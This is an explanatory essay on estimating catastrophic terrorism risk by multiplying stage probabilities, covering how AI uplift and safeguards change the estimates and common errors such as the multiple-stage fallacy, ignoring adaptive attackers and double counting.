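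*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses words instead of numbers to describe how likely conflicts that don't involve great powers on both sides are to raise the attempt rate, success rate and severity of catastrophic terrorism. Its terms, such as "realistic possibility", are those used in British intelligence assessments. This avoids false precision, but the terms don't indicate how much each factor would rise, so a reader can't tell whether the expected harm would go up by a tenth or tenfold.

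### The same arithmetic for safeguards

A safeguard lowers a factor in the model, just as AI help raises one. A safeguard that halves the chance of success at any stage every attacker must pass halves the total risk. For example, halving operational success for all three groups in the AI scenario would cut the risk in the hand calculation from 1.13% to 0.56%.

Few safeguards affect everyone equally, because a trained insider may already have what an outsider would need to obtain. A safeguard that halved operational success for everyone except PhDs would cut the risk by 40% in the AI scenario, but by only 13% without the AI advance, when PhDs account for most of the risk. In absolute terms, it would prevent about twenty times as much risk after the advance as before it. An assessment of safeguards therefore goes out of date when AI changes who the likely attackers are.

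A general formula is

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − s × u)

where s is the share of attempts the safeguard stops among people who can't avoid it, and u is the share of the risk those people account for. With s at 90% and u at 100%, a tenth of the risk remains. With u at 60%, 46% remains, and even a perfect safeguard would leave 40%.

The formula assumes that the safeguard has no effect on people with another route, but it may hinder them too. Suppose two independent routes through a stage each work half the time. Someone who can use both gets through 75% of the time, and a safeguard that closes one route lowers that to 50%, a cut of one-third. The same safeguard would completely stop someone who had only the closed route.

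ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a RAND report that applies similar reasoning to six types of attacker. RAND's analysts think cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but would mostly fail against a state, which governments have to deter instead. In the model, deterrence lowers the attempt rate but does not change the stage probabilities.

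Safeguards on AI models can remove only the risk that AI adds, because an attacker whom the AI refuses to help can still try without it. Blocking 90% of AI's effect in the main scenario would lower the risk from 1.13% to about 0.26%, and blocking all of it would restore the original 0.16%. A safeguard that stopped 90% of all attackers at acquisition, with or without AI, would lower the risk to 0.11%, below the original level. Blocking 90% of AI users may also block less than 90% of AI's effect if the people who get round the safeguard are the most capable.

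According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts in the 2025 survey thought that combining strong protections on AI models with legally required checks at acquisition would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That is a 68% reduction, and it assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to do the laboratory work. The checks would also stop some people who don't use AI, so the remaining 0.1 percentage points above the original 0.3% may understate how much risk AI would add.

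Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, calls for a "layered system" of safeguards in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). How many attackers the layers stop together depends on whether the same people can get past all of them. If two safeguards each stop 80% of attackers, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the other, 4% get past both. If the same skilled or well-connected 20% can get past both, 20% get through, the same share as with one safeguard.

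## Common mistakes when stage probabilities are multiplied

Most mistakes with stage models are in one of the numbers being multiplied, not in the multiplication itself. For example, if the same 20% of attackers can get past two safeguards, multiplying 20% by 20% is wrong. Everyone who gets past the first safeguard also gets past the second, so the second number should be 100%. Many of these mistakes make an attack look less likely than it is, though some exaggerate what AI adds.

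### Too many stages

In a chapter for the Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller argues that terrorists are extremely unlikely to explode a nuclear bomb because they would have to clear a long series of difficult hurdles. According to Kwok, Mueller draws on work by Michael Levi that identifies 20 steps, and failure at any one of them would end the plot. If terrorists had a 50% chance of success at each step, they would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts.

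This result depends heavily on the 50%. If the chance at each of the 20 steps is one in three, the result is one in 3.5 billion, close to Mueller's estimate of one in three billion, which Downes and Hobbs (2017) cite in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*. If the chance is 80%, the result is more than 1%. Hardly anyone could say whether a group's chance at a given step is nearer 50% or 80%, yet using 80% instead of 50% makes the result about 12,000 times larger.

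The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to choose middling probabilities for anything uncertain, so multiplying enough of them can make almost any event look impossible. Someone who already thinks the event unlikely will also be tempted to add stages.

Suppose an analyst estimates that a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at laboratory work, then splits that stage into three steps. If the analyst assigns each step 80%, the product is 51%, close to the original estimate. If the analyst assigns each step 50%, the product falls to 12.5%, even though the group is no less capable than before.

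| Steps in the stage | Chance per step that keeps the stage at 50% | Result with 80% per step | Result with 50% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 89% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 93% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 97% | 1.2% | 0.0001% |

An analyst who splits the stage into 20 steps has to give each step a probability of 97% to stay consistent. Such high numbers look overconfident, and Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially reluctant to assign them.

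A reader should be suspicious of a long list of similar, middling probabilities. The remedy is to estimate the whole stage as well as its steps, and to work out why the two estimates disagree. The blogger Jeff Kaufman gives an example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and war with China at 50% each, is inconsistent unless the two wars would only happen together. Kaufman had made a similar mistake in estimating whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. The first version of the estimate had so many categories of "other" problems that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

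### Success that reveals ability

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

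Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. The figures for the last two stages are easier to fault, because anyone who had got through the first four was probably a stronger candidate than most people had expected in August. The chance of getting through the later stages should therefore have been higher than the chance of getting through the first.

In an invented example, an observer thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 20% chance. The candidate's chance of passing the first stage is 50%. Strong candidates are more likely to pass, so among those who do, the chance of passing the second stage is 68%, and the chances at the remaining four, each among those who passed the stage before, are 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. The product of all six is 13%, about eight times the result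 of using 50% for every stage. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 64% chance of passing the other two.

Silver raised the estimate as the race went on. Morris (2016) reports that it had reached 12% or 13% by early January. At most two stages were over by then, and a 50% chance at each remaining stage would have given 6%. Silver later admitted that the early estimate did not come from a real statistical model, and the election analyst Sam Wang agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016). The episode is therefore better evidence against invented stage probabilities than against multiplying.

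Righetti's surgeon, with a 3% risk of error at each of 14 steps, had a 65% chance of success. Suppose that the 3% is an average, and that half of all surgeons have a 1% risk at each step and half have 5%. A surgeon who has already succeeded in ten operations is almost certainly in the 1% group, and has an 87% chance of succeeding again. The 65% estimate is about right for a surgeon with no known record, but far too low for this one.

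Treating the stages as independent also makes a group that has reached the later stages of an attack look less capable than it probably is. A group that could recruit specialists and keep their work secret for months would have to be well run, and would probably do better than most at the remaining steps too. One warning sign of this mistake is a set of probabilities that don't rise from stage to stage. Another is the word "independent", which an abstract of Mueller's *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008) uses for the barriers to a nuclear attack.

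An analyst can correct the mistake by asking at each stage what sort of group would have got that far. Dividing attackers into types, as described earlier, partly corrects it. But Yudkowsky thinks that people who imagine a surprising success adjust their views much less than people who see one. A commenter on his post applied this to Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman had tried to allow for such effects, but accepts that the difficulty of doing so is a reason to take these predictions less seriously.

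Success at one stage can also make the next one harder. A group might use up its money on acquisition or attract police attention. An analyst who automatically raised every later probability after an early success would miss this.

### Whether to multiply at all

Yudkowsky advises never estimating a probability by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. Kaufman replies that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and Kaufman thinks it works much better there than guessing the final figure. It also makes people think through everything that has to go right, which helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than they do. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament,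 used the method all the time.

The business comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can count how many visitors complete each step, while nobody has such counts for biological attacks. However, a single overall guess wouldn't be based on better data either.

In a more recent dispute, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises a blogger who multiplied five probabilities and got a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower humanity. The blogger had said explicitly that each probability was conditional on the earlier ones, and pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Harms answers that someone can call a probability conditional without having really imagined the earlier stages coming true.

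Harms also gives an example in which splitting makes a danger look larger. Suppose someone divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each one. Multiplying these gives a 37% chance of surviving the century and a 63% chance of disaster, even though 99% sounded cautious for a year the person knew nothing about. Splitting tends to lower the estimate for whichever outcome needs every step to go right, which is the attacker's success in a model of an attack and safety in a model of a defence that must hold every year.

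For biological attacks, a reasonable compromise is to multiply the probabilities of a few broad stages and compare the result with an estimate made another way. The forecasters who had not seen Righetti's model provided one such estimate.

### Repeated attempts

An actor with a 5% chance of getting through a stage on one try may be able to try again. If failures are due only to chance, the probability of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An analyst who used 5% for such an actor would understate the risk about eightfold.

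But failures may reflect a lasting lack of skill, in which case more tries help much less. The next table compares groups that each have an average 5% chance of success on the first try.

| Why people fail | Chance of at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Bad luck only | 40% |
| One person in ten has a 50% chance each time, and the rest have none | 10% |
| One person in twenty always succeeds, and the rest never do | 5% |
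| Bad luck, but practice adds one percentage point with each try | 63% |

Researchers could tell some of these cases apart by looking at second attempts. If failure were only bad luck, people who had failed once would still succeed 5% of the time on their next try. In the second row of the table, they would succeed only 2.6% of the time, because most of those who failed could not have succeeded. Recording success rates over several attempts would also show whether people were learning.

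Before adjusting a success rate for repeated attempts, an analyst should check whether the original figure already includes them. The Active Site trial's success rates do, for example, so raising them to account for repeated attempts within the same eight weeks would overstate the risk.

Compounding a risk over years has the same pitfall as compounding it over attempts. NDU Press (2018) credits the investor Warren Buffett with the argument that if the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is 10% a year and stays there for 50 years, an attack is almost certain. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the yearly chance being 10%. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or zero should put the chance over 50 years at about 50%. Averaging the two yearly figures to 5% before compounding would wrongly give 92%.

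Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are also easy to misread when they cover different periods. Arms Control Wonk (2007) describes a model by the Harvard researcher Matthew Bunn that includes the number of groups and how often each one tries, and gives a risk of just over 3% a year. Downes and Hobbs quote the same model's result for a decade, which is 29%. They also contrast Mueller's one in three billion with the view of Graham Allison, another Harvard scholar, that an attack is "more likely than not", and treat both as yearly figures. But Mueller's chapter quotes Allison as talking about a decade. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year, which shrinks the gap from 1.5 billion-fold to about 200 million-fold. A reader should check whether a probability is per attempt, per year or per decade before comparing it with another.

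### Attackers who choose their route

Engineers developed event trees, diagrams that show each possible sequence of events with a probability at every branch, to study systems such as nuclear reactors. A valve's failure rate doesn't change when someone installs a better alarm, but terrorists adapt to new defences. Downes and Hobbs recount that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, and about as many people died as before.

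In 2008 the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment for using event trees in this way. Experts had to supply the probability that attackers would make each choice, which they could do properly only if they already understood the attackers' whole decision, including how the attackers weighed their options at later stages. The government was using the assessment to try to gain that understanding. In a passage that Downes and Hobbs quote, the council said such probabilities "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". Righetti cites the review, along with a 2011 paper by Brown and Cox, as part of a long debate about whether this kind of risk assessment suits terrorism.

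For example, an attacker might have time for only one of two alternative routes through a stage, where route A works 40% of the time and route B 30%. An analyst who assumes that attackers are equally likely to take either route puts the stage probability at 35%. A safeguard then lowers route A's success rate to 5%.

| | Attackers pick at random | Attackers pick the better route |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 35% | 40% |
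| After the safeguard | 17.5% | 30% |
| Reduction | One-half | One-quarter |

The random model understates the risk both before and after the safeguard is added, and makes the safeguard look twice as effective as it is. It can also miss some of AI's effect. If AI only told attackers which route was better, without improving anyone's skill, it would still raise the stage probability from 35% to 40%.

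A model makes this mistake if it doesn't allow attackers to respond when a safeguard or an AI system changes their options. To correct it, the analyst should calculate what the attacker would gain from each option and use those gains to predict the attacker's choice. Bunn, whose own model leaves out this response, warns that adversaries learn, and that a simple model can clarify thinking but cannot provide "the answer".

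Assuming that attackers always choose well has the opposite fault. Aum Shinrikyo went on to release material that probably didn't work, which a well-informed attacker would hardly have done. The two columns of the table are therefore better treated as a range, with the second closer to the truth for a capable and patient group. Downes and Hobbs go further and argue that no number for nuclear terrorism is meaningful, because so little relevant data exists. They would use models only to organise thinking and find where people disagree. But an agency with a limited budget still has to compare safeguards, and it can use a range to check whether their ranking depends on how attackers choose.

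### Mistakes that exaggerate what AI adds

Analysts can mistakenly count one benefit of AI at several stages. Suppose 100 people finish a plan, and half of the plans contain a mistake that will ruin the laboratory work. Of the 50 people with sound plans, 20 succeed in the laboratory. If AI corrects all the flawed plans, 40 people succeed instead of 20, which doubles the chance of success.

An analyst might describe this by raising the chance of success at planning from 50% to 100%, because all the plans are now sound, and at laboratory work from 20% to 40%, because twice as many of the 100 people succeed there. Multiplying gives 10% without AI and 40% with it, a fourfold increase. But this counts the people with bad plans as failures at both stages. Counting them only at planning makes the chance of success at laboratory work 40% both without AI (20 of 50 people) and with it (40 of 100).

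The easiest way to spot double counting is to follow a fixed number of people through the model, with and without AI, and ask where each additional success comes from. An analyst can count AI's help at several stages if it prevents different failures at each. The analyst should also check the number of attempts for double counting. Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of how AI would change quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of how it would change probabilities. An analyst could therefore count AI's effect on motivation twice without the total looking unusual.

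Another mistake is to treat success at a test task as success at a whole stage. Murray and colleagues call capability tests "an imperfect proxy" for risk, partly because people who test each ability alone miss how abilities interact. Suppose AI raises success at a test task from 20% to 60%, and 30% of the people who can do the task can also do the rest of the stage. The stage probability then rises from 6% to 18%. An analyst who treated the task as the whole stage would report a gain of 40 percentage points instead of 12.

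Even the 12-point increase may be an overestimate. People who succeed at the task without AI have shown some ability, but those who succeed only with its help may have less. If just 10% of the additional people could do the rest of the stage, the stage probability would rise only to 10%, which is about a 1.7-fold increase rather than a threefold one. Because AI can weaken the link between success and skill, an analyst can't assume that a conditional probability measured without AI still holds with it. If AI also helps with the rest of the stage, the true figure could be higher than 10%. To find out, researchers would have to follow the people who passed the task with AI through the remaining work.

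The last mistake is to assume that the constraint AI has just removed was the only one left. In the earlier example of a hypothetical group facing four stages, AI raised the chance of success in laboratory work to 90%, but the group's chance of overall success was still only 16%. Someone who thought laboratory work was the only real obstacle might put the overall chance at 90%, more than five times the actual figure.

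Warnings about nuclear terrorism have often focused on one barrier. Mueller's chapter quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1946 that if three or four men could smuggle in the parts of an atomic bomb, they could "destroy New York". That may have been true, but the men would first have had to obtain those parts. Nobody has carried out such an attack, though Mueller also thinks that terrorist groups have had only a limited desire to try.

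When an estimate goes straight from a new AI capability to a number of deaths, a reader should ask what was assumed about the stages AI didn't help with. An analyst can correct the estimate by working out the binding constraint again after every change. Sceptics have to do this too. If they expect another constraint to take over, they should name it and estimate how many of the people who reach that stage would fail there.
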